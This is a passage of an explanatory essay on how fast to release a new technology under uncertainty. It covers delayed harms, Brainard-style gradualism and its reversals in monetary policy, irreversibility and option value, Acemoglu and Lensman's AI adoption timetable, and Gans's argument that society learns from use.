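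The pace of a release depends on how its harms appear over time. Fraud on a payment service produces some complaints in the first week and more over the following months. A planner who knows the usual pattern can estimate the eventual total from the early complaints and adjust before the rest arrive. An illness that takes two years to develop gives no early signal. The planner then has to either wait before expanding, as drug trials do before raising the dose, or keep exposure small enough that any hidden harm would be tolerable.

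### What silence means when nobody knows the delay

A planner who waits for the full delay needs to know how long it is. If the delay is unknown, a quiet period could mean that there is no harm or that the harm has yet to appear. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of harm after a quiet period as

pS/(pS + 1 − p)

where p is the chance of harm at the start and S is the chance that a real harm would still be hidden.

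Suppose p is 20%, as for the online service, but any harm is much slower to appear. One planner knows that the delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of 13.5 months. Another thinks the average is equally likely to be 3 or 24 months. Both expect a real harm to take 13.5 months to appear, but they draw different conclusions when no harm has appeared yet.

| Quiet months | Chance of harm if the average delay is known to be 13.5 months | Chance of harm if the average is equally likely to be 3 or 24 months |
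|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 13.5% |
| 12 | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| 24 | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 36 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 60 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

At first, the absence of visible harm is more reassuring to a planner who is unsure of the delay than to one who is sure of it, because a harm with an average delay of three months would probably have appeared. After about 21 months, the order reverses. By then a fast harm is almost ruled out. The remaining danger is a slow harm, and each further month without visible harm is only weak evidence against it.

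If the planner knows the average delay, a harm still hidden after a year will take another 13.5 months to appear on average, the same as at the start. For a planner who is unsure whether the harm is the fast or the slow kind, the expected wait rises from 13.5 months to more than 23, because a harm that has stayed hidden for a year is almost certainly the slow kind. A year without visible harm makes this planner think harm is less likely, but also that any harm that does exist will probably stay hidden for longer.

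How uncertainty about the delay affects the holding time depends on how much assurance the planner wants. If the chance of harm must be below 10% before the next step, a planner who is unsure of the delay can take that step after about 6 months, while one who knows the average delay has to wait 11. If the limit is 1%, the unsure planner has to wait about 60 months and the other about 43. Uncertainty about the delay can therefore justify moving sooner when the next step is modest, and waiting longer when it would be disastrous if the harm were real.

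A period without reported harm is evidence of safety only for people who have used the technology long enough for a delayed harm to appear. When a service grows tenfold a month, nine-tenths of its users joined in the latest step, and only one in a thousand was using it three months earlier. A year without complaints since launch is weak evidence about a harm that depends on how the latest users differ from earlier ones.

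### Forgetting what is already on the way

A planner can avoid overreacting to a known delay by keeping track of effects that have not yet appeared. Experiments suggest that people are bad at this. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) studied the Beer Distribution Game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player orders beer from the next one up the chain and waits several weeks for it to arrive. Holding a case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer costs $1.00.

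Customer demand starts at four cases a week, rises to eight in week 5 and stays there. That small change produced large swings. Players ran short and ordered more, then ordered more again before the first orders arrived. When all the beer arrived, they had far too much and almost stopped ordering. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, and the average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

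Sterman estimated how much attention each of 44 players paid to beer they had ordered but not received. On average they counted only 34% of it, and just five players counted more than two-thirds. One factory manager ignored it entirely and ordered about two-thirds of the shortage each week for three weeks before any of the new beer arrived. Orders rose to 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. Another factory manager counted everything on order and, despite facing larger swings in demand, placed steadier orders than the distributor that factory supplied.

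Sterman's rule worked best when it counted everything on order and corrected the whole shortage at once. As in Cooper and Fischer's model, accounting for past actions made it safe to respond strongly. Players who forgot past orders would have needed to correct less of the shortage at a time.

Most players did not see that they had caused the swings. When asked to draw customer demand, they usually sketched a surge to between 12 and 40 cases followed by a collapse, and many thought that better forecasts would have helped. The players were not allowed to discuss their plans, which may have made matters worse. But in an earlier experiment by Sterman, people who played alone, with perfect information and no time limit, made the same mistake.

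The online service could easily mislead its planner in this way. Suppose the planner closes it when the first harm appears, after months with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 users. Closing it prevents new harm, but harm already done takes three months to appear, so monthly reports will rise a hundredfold after the closure. A planner who forgot the delay might conclude that the closure had failed and impose further restrictions. The planner exposed so many people by making the opposite mistake, adding users because reports were still low.

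People may be able to learn to manage delays through practice. In two experiments by Fu and Gonzalez, participants played the beer game repeatedly and improved significantly. The planner of a new technology has fewer chances to practise because each round can last months or years, and the next technology may have a different delay.

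## When does uncertainty call for a larger or faster step?

In Brainard's calculation, uncertainty about the outcome grows with the size of the action, so a planner can reduce it by doing less. In some other problems, the uncertainty grows with whatever the planner leaves undone, so doing more makes the outcome safer.

### A problem that may last longer than expected

Suppose a quantity is 100 units above its target. A fixed share of any gap, known as its persistence, carries over from each period to the next. The planner thinks this share is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The planner can make one correction of known strength, which takes effect in the next period.

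On average 50 units will remain by then, but the best correction is about 64. A correction of 50 would leave the gap 30 units too high if persistence is 0.8 and 30 too low if it is 0.2. A period later, the high miss would still be 24 units, while the low one would have shrunk to 6. From the first miss on, the squared misses would add up to 2,500 in the high case and about 940 in the low case. Correcting by 64 instead risks a larger overshoot, but one that would soon fade, and it lowers the expected loss by a fifth.

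*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* found the same asymmetry in a simulation with a thousand random values of persistence. When the strength of policy was uncertain instead, the best response was weaker than under certainty, as in Brainard's model. The result for persistence depends on the policy-maker not learning from the first period's outcome how persistent the gap is. With that knowledge, the policy-maker could correct any miss in the next period. Impatience also weakens the result, because the reason to respond forcefully is to avoid later losses.

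The finding goes back to Craine (1979), in *Optimal monetary policy with uncertainty*. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, extended it to inflation, and found that a stronger response now can reduce uncertainty about where inflation will go later. The algebra mirrors Brainard's. If the planner leaves a gap of z, and its persistence has mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected squared gap in the next period is

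(m² + σ²)z²

Brainard's variance multiplies the square of the action, while this one multiplies the square of what remains.

Uncertainty about persistence does not always call for a stronger response. Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, notes that Söderström's result holds only if the central bank cares about output as well as inflation. A bank that cares only about inflation already plans to close the whole expected gap, so uncertainty about persistence gives it no reason to do more. Craine found a stronger response even with a single target, which Pinkwart attributes to different assumptions about whether persistence is correlated with new shocks. In Cooper and Fischer's model of lags, random persistence weakened the best response because it also made the effect of policy unpredictable.

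Uncertainty about how long a harm will last can favour a larger or smaller release of a technology, depending on the source of the harm. It favours a larger release if the technology is meant to remove an existing problem. If the technology causes the harm, it favours a smaller release, because the uncertainty grows with the size of the release. The planner of the online service, unsure whether its harm would fade after people stopped using it, should therefore admit fewer users at the start and remove them faster once the harm appears.

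### An action that is strongest when it is most needed

Correlation between the strength of the action and random events can also reverse Brainard's advice. Let c be their covariance, which is positive if the action tends to be strong when events make the gap larger. The best action becomes

r = (kx + c)/(k² + σ²)

Suppose the gap is 100, the expected effect is 1 per unit with a standard deviation of 0.5, and random events have a standard deviation of 100. If the effect and the random events are uncorrelated, the best step is 80. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 112, which is more than the planner would do under full knowledge, and with a correlation of −0.8 it is 48. Unlike before, the best step depends on the size of the random events when the two are correlated.

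Martin describes a central bank whose policy is strongest when inflation is most persistent. This positive correlation makes forceful policy less risky than it looks, though Martin thought this an optimistic way to run an economy. The evidence Martin cites is mostly against more active policy under uncertainty. Studies of the United States and Britain found little sign that uncertainty called for it, while a study of Australia did find such signs.

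If a vaccine protects best against the fastest-spreading strain of a disease, its effectiveness is positively correlated with the speed of spread, and its release should be larger than its average effect suggests. If the fastest-spreading strain escapes the vaccine, the correlation is negative, and relying heavily on that vaccine is riskier.

### Planning for the worst case

So far the planner could assign probabilities to the possible effects, but with a new technology there may be no basis for doing so. One alternative is to choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Economists call this approach *robust control* and took it from engineering. Early work on monetary policy by Sargent, Giannoni, and Onatski and Stock found that a central bank planning this way should respond more forcefully than one facing no uncertainty.

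Barlevy argues that these economists recommended forceful action because of the particular problems they studied. In Brainard's problem, worst-case planning can lead to more action, less action or none. The table applies Barlevy's solution to a gap of 100, with a best guess of 1 for the effect per unit.

| Range of possible effects per unit | Best worst-case action | Largest possible miss |
|---|---|---|
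| Exactly 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 143 | 71 |
| −0.2 to 1.2 | 0 | 100 |

When the planner knows that the action helps, the best choice is the one that would miss the target by the same amount whether the effect is the weakest or the strongest in the range. The planner therefore does less if the action could turn out far too strong, and more if it could turn out far too weak. If the action might make matters worse, the planner does nothing.

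That last change is abrupt. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.01 to −0.01, with the top still at 1.2, moves the best action from 165 to zero. The largest possible miss barely changes, from 98 to 100. Yet if the true effect is 0.6, an action of 165 closes nearly the whole gap, while inaction leaves all of it. Barlevy sees a "tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in choosing a policy for such a small gain in one extreme case.

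The case for a stronger correction when persistence is uncertain also doesn't depend on pessimism. In the earlier example, where persistence was either 0.2 or 0.8, a worst-case planner would choose a correction of about 57, while a planner minimising the expected loss would choose 64. Both exceed the obvious 50 because underreacting to a lasting problem causes a larger loss than overreacting to a brief one.

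Giannoni's result comes instead from uncertainty about the trade-off between two goals. In Barlevy's simplified version, a shock adds 10 points to inflation, and the central bank can reduce inflation only by giving up output. If each point of lost output lowers inflation by 1 point and the bank cares equally about both goals, it accepts 5 points of extra inflation and 5 points of lost output. If each point of lost output might lower inflation by as little as 0.5 points, the worst-case planner acts as if that were true and accepts 8 points of extra inflation and 4 points of lost output. This planner protects output more and fights inflation less, so whether the policy counts as aggressive depends on which goal one looks at.

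The conclusion then depends on which cases the planner includes. Garga, Herbst and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications*, a background paper for the Federal Reserve's review of its strategy, warn that worst-case advice can be sensitive to how the modeller defines the worst case. A planner who considers only the ways a technology could do damage will conclude that it should wait, while one who considers only the dangers of going without it will use the same method to conclude that it should not.

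### When people expect a weak response

In 2019, Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank (ECB), defended a cautious decision by saying that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, show how this can fail when the people in the room know what the central bank is going to do. They add one term to Brainard's model, the inflation that people expect:

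inflation = expected inflation + shock − φr

Here r is the real interest rate's deviation from its normal level, and φ is its uncertain effect. If people's expectations are fixed, the central bank should follow Brainard and respond less than it would under certainty.

Suppose a shock would push inflation 1 point below target, φ is expected to be 1, and uncertainty reduces the bank's response to three-quarters of what it would otherwise be. If the shock is a surprise, the bank cuts its rate by 0.75 points, and inflation ends up 0.25 points too low on average. The bank accepts this miss because the smaller cut makes the result more predictable.

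If people see the shock coming, they expect inflation to be 0.25 points too low, which widens the gap the bank has to close from 1 point to 1.25. The bank again offsets three-quarters of the gap, leaving 0.31 points, and people lower their expectations further. This continues until they expect inflation to be a third of a point too low. The gap is then 1.33 points, and three-quarters of that is 1 point. So the bank cuts its rate by as much as if it had ignored the uncertainty, but inflation still misses the target by a third of a point.

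Dupraz and colleagues call this the *cautiousness bias*. For a foreseen shock, inflation misses its target by v² times the shock's effect, where v is the relative uncertainty and the effect is how far the shock would move inflation if expectations were on target and policy did not respond. When v is 1, the miss is as large as that effect.

In a second version of the model, people update their information only about once a year on average. The bank can hold back at first, but has to catch up as people notice that inflation is low. Because expected inflation has fallen, the bank's announced rate eventually drops further than it would have without caution, and could reach the point where the bank cannot cut it any more.

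In the model, the remedy is to promise a full response to shocks that people can foresee. It still makes sense to respond less strongly to surprises. A government could also appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does. The problem is unusually clear-cut in the model because it assumes that the public knows exactly how strong policy is while the central bank does not. A public that was equally unsure, or paid little attention, might not offset the bank's caution so completely.

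A similar bias can arise in a release only if people's expectations of the planner change the problem. If hospitals expect a scarce drug to arrive in small batches, they may hoard it, and the planner has to supply more to end the shortage. If fraudsters expect a mild response to the first complaints about a payment service, more of them will target it. But many harms don't depend on expectations. A skin cream, for example, causes the same number of rashes whatever its users expect the company to do next.

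### When central banks gave up small steps

Central banks have kept to gradualism in some uncertain periods and dropped it in others. Jefferson recalls that in the late 1990s Fed chairman Alan Greenspan suspected that rising productivity would allow low unemployment without higher inflation. Many of his colleagues expected the economy to overheat, but he repeatedly persuaded them to wait one more meeting. Inflation fell from above 2% in 1996 to below 2% in the next two years, while the economy added 9.3 million jobs. The Fed raised its main rate only once.

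Waiting did not work as well in the financial crisis a decade later. The Fed cut its rate by half a point in September 2007 and continued in quarter-point steps. In January 2008, it sped up, cutting three-quarters of a point at an unscheduled meeting, and after the crisis deepened that September it quickly cut the rate almost to zero. Jefferson thinks the Fed was more assertive because it knew that rates might soon be as low as they could go, and a central bank that expects to lose the ability to act has a reason to act sooner.

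The inflation that began in 2021 was closer to Craine and Söderström's problem. Euro-area inflation rose from early that year and had passed 10% by October 2022, the highest since the currency began. Nobody knew how long it would last. In August 2022 Isabel Schnabel of the ECB's executive board said that most central bankers had underestimated the persistence of inflation for a year and a half. She concluded that "central banks need to act forcefully", as Reuters' *ECB needs to act forcefully against inflation to maintain trust, Schnabel says* (2022) reported. According to Capital Economics, François Villeroy de Galhau, governor of the Banque de France, suggested at about the same time that orderly moves now mattered more than gradual ones. Economists at the Banque de France had described the cautiousness bias two years earlier. The ECB raised rates by three-quarters of a point in early September,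 as Western & Southern's *Is the Global Economy Entering an Era of Great Volatility* notes.

*Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024) estimates how much higher the ECB should have raised interest rates. In early 2023, a forecast based on the ECB's usual behaviour had the policy rate peaking at 3.7%. A policy designed to cope with very persistent inflation would have raised that peak by up to 0.6 percentage points, and the ECB later made about half of that additional increase. In the paper's simulations, a central bank that assumed low persistence and corrected itself when it learned otherwise had to raise rates much more sharply later, while overestimating persistence generally did little harm.

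These numbers support acting early and forcefully, but they come from a model, and the episode is a weak test of it. Cheaper energy helped to bring inflation down from late 2022, so the fall does not show how much the rate rises achieved. Forceful action also looks right in hindsight here, just as Greenspan's patience does in the 1990s, but neither approach is always right. In Garga and colleagues' simulations, a rule that moved interest rates gradually did better than a faster one on the most likely path for the economy, but worse when a recession struck.

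Greenspan's patience would have been damaging if inflation had become self-reinforcing. That risk was much greater in 2022, when prices were already rising fast and Schnabel saw signs that the public was losing trust in central banks.

### Releasing a remedy for a growing danger

All of these results concern closing a gap, which should be measured from the policy whose outcome varies least. In a passage that Dupraz and colleagues quote, Brainard warned against measuring it from last period's policy. Doing nothing is therefore the cautious choice only when the planner can predict its results better than those of acting. This is usually the case for a new product that nobody urgently needs, but it may not be for a remedy for a danger growing at an unknown rate, such as a treatment for a spreading disease or a tool that lets defenders fix software flaws before attackers find them.

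Suppose 1,000 people have caught a new disease. A treatment would stop the outbreak at once if everyone at risk took it, but there is a one-in-five chance of a fault that would make 100,000 of them ill. The expected harm of releasing it now is therefore 20,000 illnesses. A four-month trial would find any fault and let the maker correct it, but the disease would spread in the meantime.

If the total number of cases is sure to double every month, it will reach 16,000 by the end of the trial. There will be 15,000 new cases during the wait, fewer than the 20,000 illnesses expected from an immediate release, so the planner should finish the trial.

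Now suppose the total is equally likely to stay at 1,000 or to triple every month. The treatment is the same, and the average monthly growth factor is still 2. But after four months the total will be either 1,000 or 81,000, for an average of 41,000, so the expected loss from waiting rises to 40,000. Releasing the treatment at once is now better than finishing the trial.

This holds even if harm grows no faster than the number of cases, whereas Brainard's result required harm to grow faster. Growth compounds, so the fast outbreak adds far more cases than the slow one avoids. The result does depend on the growth rate being fixed but unknown. If the rate varied independently from month to month around the same average, the expected total would be 16,000 again.

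The planner can also start the trial and release the treatment early if the outbreak proves to be the fast kind. The table shows the expected number of new illnesses from the disease and the treatment together.

| Plan | Cases sure to double each month | Cases either level or tripling each month |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Finish the trial | 15,000 | 40,000 |
| Start the trial, release if cases are tripling (known after one month) | 15,000 | 11,000 |
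| Start the trial, release if cases are tripling (known after three months) | 15,000 | 23,000 |

The planner should wait a month if that is long enough to reveal how fast the disease is spreading, but should release the treatment now if finding out would take three months. A long delay in learning how fast a danger is growing can therefore be a reason to release the remedy sooner, even though a long delay in seeing a technology's harms is a reason to hold back.

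Doubt about whether the treatment works, by contrast, is a reason to wait. If it fails, people risk side effects and the outbreak continues until the trial produces a better version. If the treatment has less than an even chance of stopping the outbreak, releasing it immediately would be worse than finishing the trial, even though the disease might be tripling every month.

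## How should the pace change when a step cannot be undone?

Brainard's argument for smaller steps applies only if harm grows faster than use. Irreversibility is a different reason for a planner to hold back, and it applies even if harm is proportional to use and the planner cares only about the average result.

### The value of waiting for an answer

Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being harmful. Releasing it brings 10 units of benefit if it is safe and does 30 units of harm if it is not. Nobody can undo the release. Releasing now yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 on average. If a year of laboratory work would show whether the technology is safe, the planner can wait and release it only if it is. Starting a year late reduces the benefit to 9, so waiting yields 0.8 × 9, or 7.2 on average.

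Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this argument for wild land that nobody could restore once it was built on. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied it to a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they care only about the average result. The prospect of learning more is a reason to favour choices that planners can still change. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*.

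The table varies the example. In the second row, a year's delay reduces both the benefit and the harm by a tenth.

| Situation | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, and the year gives the answer | 2 | 7.2 |
| Irreversible, and the year teaches nothing | 2 | 1.8 |
| Rollback limits the loss to 3, and the year gives the answer | 7.4 | 7.2 |

The difference between 7.2 and 1.8 is the option value of waiting. The OECD explains that this value exists only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn occur together.

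Rollback makes immediate release the better choice, but only by a small margin and only if the rollback is reliable. If it failed in one case in ten and the full loss of 30 followed, releasing now would yield 6.9, and waiting would be better. For immediate release to remain the better choice, the rollback would have to work more than 96% of the time. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot roll back the release.

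Irreversibility by itself is a reason to wait rather than to take small steps. Releasing to a tenth of the users now and to the rest once the answer is known would yield about 6.7, which is less than waiting would yield. A small irreversible first stage is worthwhile only if it provides information that waiting would not.

People seem to understand the basic point. In Rauchs and Willinger's experiment (*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, 1996), the choices of participants who expected more information strongly supported Henry's result.

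### When the prospect of learning is a reason to do more

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared people who face the same uncertainty today but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. If the first decision is all or nothing, expecting to learn more never makes an irreversible commitment more attractive, whatever the person's attitude to risk. Someone who has already committed cannot use new information, so better information can only add to the value of waiting.

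The effect also holds for a planner who can turn any share of a piece of farmland into highway but cannot turn it back. The more the planner expects to learn before the second round of building, the less land the planner paves in the first. But a planner who would build more highway whatever a study found has no reason to build less while waiting for it. Similarly, a pending study should affect the size of a technology release only if one of its possible results would make the planner wish the release had been smaller.

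The effect can disappear when today's choice also changes how well off people will be later. Epstein considers a saver who will soon learn more about investment returns. Money spent now can't be saved later, so the saver has a reason to spend less until the returns are clearer. But better information also improves the saver's prospects, which is a reason to spend more now. Whether the saver spends more or less depends on how risk-averse they are.

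Expecting to learn more later can even make an irreversible commitment larger. Suppose a firm has to order machines before it learns the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers cannot easily replace machines, a firm that expects good information about the price may order more machines, because it will need them to take advantage of a high price.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a problem closer to a staged release. People use a substance that may be toxic, and the damage depends on their total use. Scientists will report on the danger before people decide how much more to use. The prospect of that report justifies using less now only if people's *prudence* is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier, while risk aversion measures how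 much they dislike the risk itself.

The condition comes from two opposing effects. Good information will let people use the substance freely if it is safe and cut back if it is not. They can therefore expect to be better off, which gives them less reason to hold back today. But their future use will depend on what the scientists find. This makes the future less predictable, and prudent people prepare for that uncertainty by using less today.

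For a standard family of preferences, prudence is high enough only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. At exactly 1, the prospect of information does not affect present use. Estimates of the coefficient range from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not settle whether it is below 1.

Gollier and colleagues then assumed that people cannot remove the substance faster than it decays naturally, which adds a reason for caution. In a simulation with a coefficient of 0.5, expecting a report that would shift even odds to 70–30 cut first-period use from 10 to 4 if people could remove the substance, and to below 2 if they could not. With a coefficient of 2, better information increased use if people could remove the substance, but sometimes increased and sometimes reduced it if they could not.

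Expecting to know more soon is a strong argument against an irreversible, all-or-nothing release, but a weaker one against continuing to use something whose harm builds up gradually, if the planner can stop when the new information arrives.

Holding back can have irreversible effects too. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, modelled a government that can make one permanent cut in pollution, at an unrecoverable cost. Pollution does lasting damage while the government waits. The cost of that damage fluctuates, and the government does not know whether its trend is up or down. Larger fluctuations made it best to act later on average, but a wider gap between the possible trends made it best to act earlier. The best time to act can therefore depend more on the kind of uncertainty than on the amount.

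### A disaster that may never come

Acemoglu and Lensman work out a full timetable for adopting a technology that some users may be unable to give up. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, each sector of the economy suffers damage for as long as it keeps using the new technology.

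Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. If μ is that probability and λ is the chance per year that the disaster strikes if it is coming, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). The reasoning is the same as for the online service with an unknown delay, and we learn only by waiting.

A sector should switch when its gain this year exceeds the expected cost of being stuck. That cost is μ × λ × η times the total loss from being stuck, where η is the probability that a sector cannot switch back. Sectors differ in how much damage they would suffer each year after a disaster, measured as a multiple of the new technology's quality. The planner lets a sector adopt if its damage is below a threshold L:

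L = α + (ρ − gₙ) × [(α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gₒ)]

Here α is how well the new technology suits the sector, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and gₙ and gₒ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. The quality gap, q, is the logarithm of the ratio between their qualities. The threshold rises as the new technology's lead in quality grows and as the planner comes to think a disaster is less likely.

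In their calibration, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of a disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to include lesser harms. They assume that a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average, and that half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the discount rate is 4%. The old and new technologies start at the same quality, but the old one grows by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%.

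Full adoption then takes about 40 years with the slower growth rate and almost 60 with the faster one. The formula gives the path in between, as long as no disaster occurs.

| Year | Probability that a disaster is still to come | Sectors using the technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using the technology, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
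| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

A 5% risk can justify keeping 71% of sectors waiting in year 30 because a sector that gets stuck can lose so much. With 2.6% growth, a sector that switches that year gains about 16% of what it would produce that year with the new technology. The chance that a disaster strikes that year and leaves the sector stuck is only about 0.13%, but if its damage is five times its output, being stuck would mean losing the equivalent of 327 years of that output. The expected loss is 43% of a year's output, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait. For a sector whose damage is one and a half times its output, the expected loss is only 10%, so it should already have switched.

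Adoption is gradual in this model because sectors differ, not because anyone learns from small steps. If every sector faced the average damage of three times output, all of them would wait until about year 35 and then switch. For a single product whose users all face the same danger, the best policy in the model is one long wait followed by full release.

With 2.6% growth, adoption rises by 26 percentage points between years 20 and 30 and by 49 points in the following ten years. This acceleration depends on sectors differing in the damage they would suffer. If they differ instead in how much they gain from the technology, learning tends to favour adoption that slows down once a disaster has become unlikely.

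### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

A technology that improves faster should be adopted sooner, because it quickly becomes much better than the old one. In the calibration, adoption starts around year 9 with 3.8% growth and around year 18 with 2.6% growth. After about year 22, however, the faster-growing technology should be used in fewer sectors than the slower-growing one.

A sector that cannot stop using a harmful technology suffers damage that grows with the technology. A yearly loss that grows at rate gₙ has a present value of 1/(ρ − gₙ) times its first-year value, where ρ is the discount rate. With a discount rate of 4%, that is 71 times at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. The benefits of a safe technology become just as valuable in the long run, but a short delay gives up very little of them. The best level of adoption at any given date therefore falls to zero as the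 growth rate approaches the discount rate.

The result depends on damage growing in proportion to the technology's quality. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage fixed in their *Online Appendix* (2024), adoption is much quicker overall, and faster growth speeds it up. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. Some delay is still worthwhile in those sectors, and any chance that the damage will prove large lengthens that delay.

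Acemoglu and Lensman argue that many feared harms from AI grow with its capabilities. That is plausible for disinformation, which becomes more persuasive as models write better. It is less plausible for the harm to students who stop practising their writing, because further improvements may add little to that harm once a model writes well enough to do their homework.

### How far to trust the timetable

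Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the values in their calibration are very uncertain. Changing one value at a time in their formula shows how much each affects the year of full adoption.

| Change to the calibration | 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 59 |
| Initial probability of disaster is 10%, not 20% | 32 | 46 |
| A disaster takes 1 year to arrive on average, not 20 | 7 | 8 |
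| A disaster takes 40 years to arrive on average | 51 | 83 |
| A tenth of sectors cannot switch back, not half | 22 | 34 |
| Discount rate is 5%, not 4% | 36 | 32 |

When a step cannot be undone, the pace should depend most on how long a disaster would take to appear. If it would appear within about a year, a few years without one are enough to conclude that it is very unlikely. The timetable of 40 to 60 years therefore follows largely from the assumption that a disaster would take decades to appear. Making the technology easier to give up also shortens the wait, by almost half if the share of sectors that cannot give it up falls from a half to a tenth.

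The discount rate has to exceed the growth rate, or the future benefits add up to infinity and the model cannot compare one timetable with another. Permanent damage counts for so much because growth, at 3.8%, is only just below the 4% discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, the faster-growing technology reaches full adoption first, so the surprising result about faster growth depends, in this calibration, on a one-point difference in the discount rate that economists could easily dispute.

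The model also simplifies by assuming a risk-neutral planner, who treats a disaster that hits every sector at once as no worse than separate disasters with the same expected damage. Most people would fear the single large disaster more. Harm in the model is measured as lost output, which is a poor measure of human extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman cite work by the economist Chad Jones showing that the decision to use a life-threatening AI depends crucially on how risk-averse society is.

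The planner's problem also leaves out rivals. In the example at the start of this section, waiting yields 7.2 because it avoids the harm completely. If a rival were certain to release the same technology and cause the same harm, waiting would yield only 1.2 and releasing now would be better. But waiting remains better unless the rival is more than about 87% likely to do so.

The assumption about learning may be the most important. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anybody develops the land. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that people might learn more from early use, as Gans argues. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the irreversibility effect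 can vanish when new information comes only from an irreversible commitment, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

### Restricting the most dangerous uses first

Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, the damage in a sector is four times output, but firms bear only two times output. With 2.6% growth, about 92% of sectors would use the technology by year 30, compared with the 29% that would be best for society.

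A tax on using the technology before any disaster could correct this. For the sector in the example, the right tax in year 30 would be about 19% of its output from the new technology. The tax has to differ between sectors, and a regulator may not know enough to set the right tax for each.

A uniform tax can slow adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first. This matters when the uses that do the most damage to society harm their adopters the least. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. If the most harmful sectors always bear the least damage themselves, the best uniform tax keeps every sector out until a certain date and then lets them all in.

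They therefore propose a *regulatory sandbox*, in which sectors whose potential damage is below a limit may adopt freely while the others wait until a set date. They prove that when firms bear only part of the damage, some sandbox of this kind is always better than no regulation. Setting the limit too low would delay safe sectors needlessly, while setting it too high would let dangerous ones adopt early. Combining the sandbox with a uniform tax works better than either alone.

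The regulator needs only a rough idea of which uses are most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman see a similar approach in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, which set stricter rules for uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. They recommend updating such rules as the technology improves and people learn more about its risks. The next step in a staged release could therefore be to allow a new kind of use instead of adding users, starting with the uses that people could most easily give up.

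Gans finds that in many cases, making companies liable for harm after it occurs works better than restricting them in advance. With liability, the regulator does not have to predict which uses will be harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman leave such after-the-fact charges out of their analysis, partly because they doubt that governments would impose them once the firms that can stop using the technology have done so. Bankruptcy also limits how much liability can deter, as in the earlier example of the online service, and this matters most for the large, lasting harms that make waiting valuable.

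## Does society learn more by waiting or by using the technology?

The timetable of 40 to 60 years depends on people learning by waiting. If they learn only from use, as Gans assumes, they learn nothing during a pause. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short summary of Gans's work, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head", because faster adoption then reveals harms sooner.

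### Gans's two-period model

A planner chooses the share of people, x, who may use a technology in the first period, and chooses again in the second. Each user gains b per period. With probability μ the technology is harmful and does damage d per user, where d is larger than b. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm by the end of the first period equals x, so releasing it to 30% of people reveals the harm 30% of the time, and releasing it to no one never does. The second period counts for δ times as much as the first.

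Suppose that b is 1, d is 4, μ is 20% and δ is 0.9. The average user then brings a net benefit of 0.2 per period. If the planner can withdraw the technology, and will admit everyone in the second period unless harm has shown, the expected net benefit is

x(b − μd) + δ(b − μd) + δμx(d − b) = 0.2x + 0.18 + 0.54x

The first term is what early users gain. The second is what the next period would be worth without any new evidence, and the third is the value of the evidence, which lets the planner avoid a loss of 3 per user. Both terms that contain x are positive, so the planner should admit everyone at once. Most of the gain from doing so comes from the evidence.

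Evidence can even justify a release that makes society worse off at first. Without learning, the planner should release only if the chance of harm is below b/d, or 25%. With learning and a reliable rollback, full release is worthwhile up to

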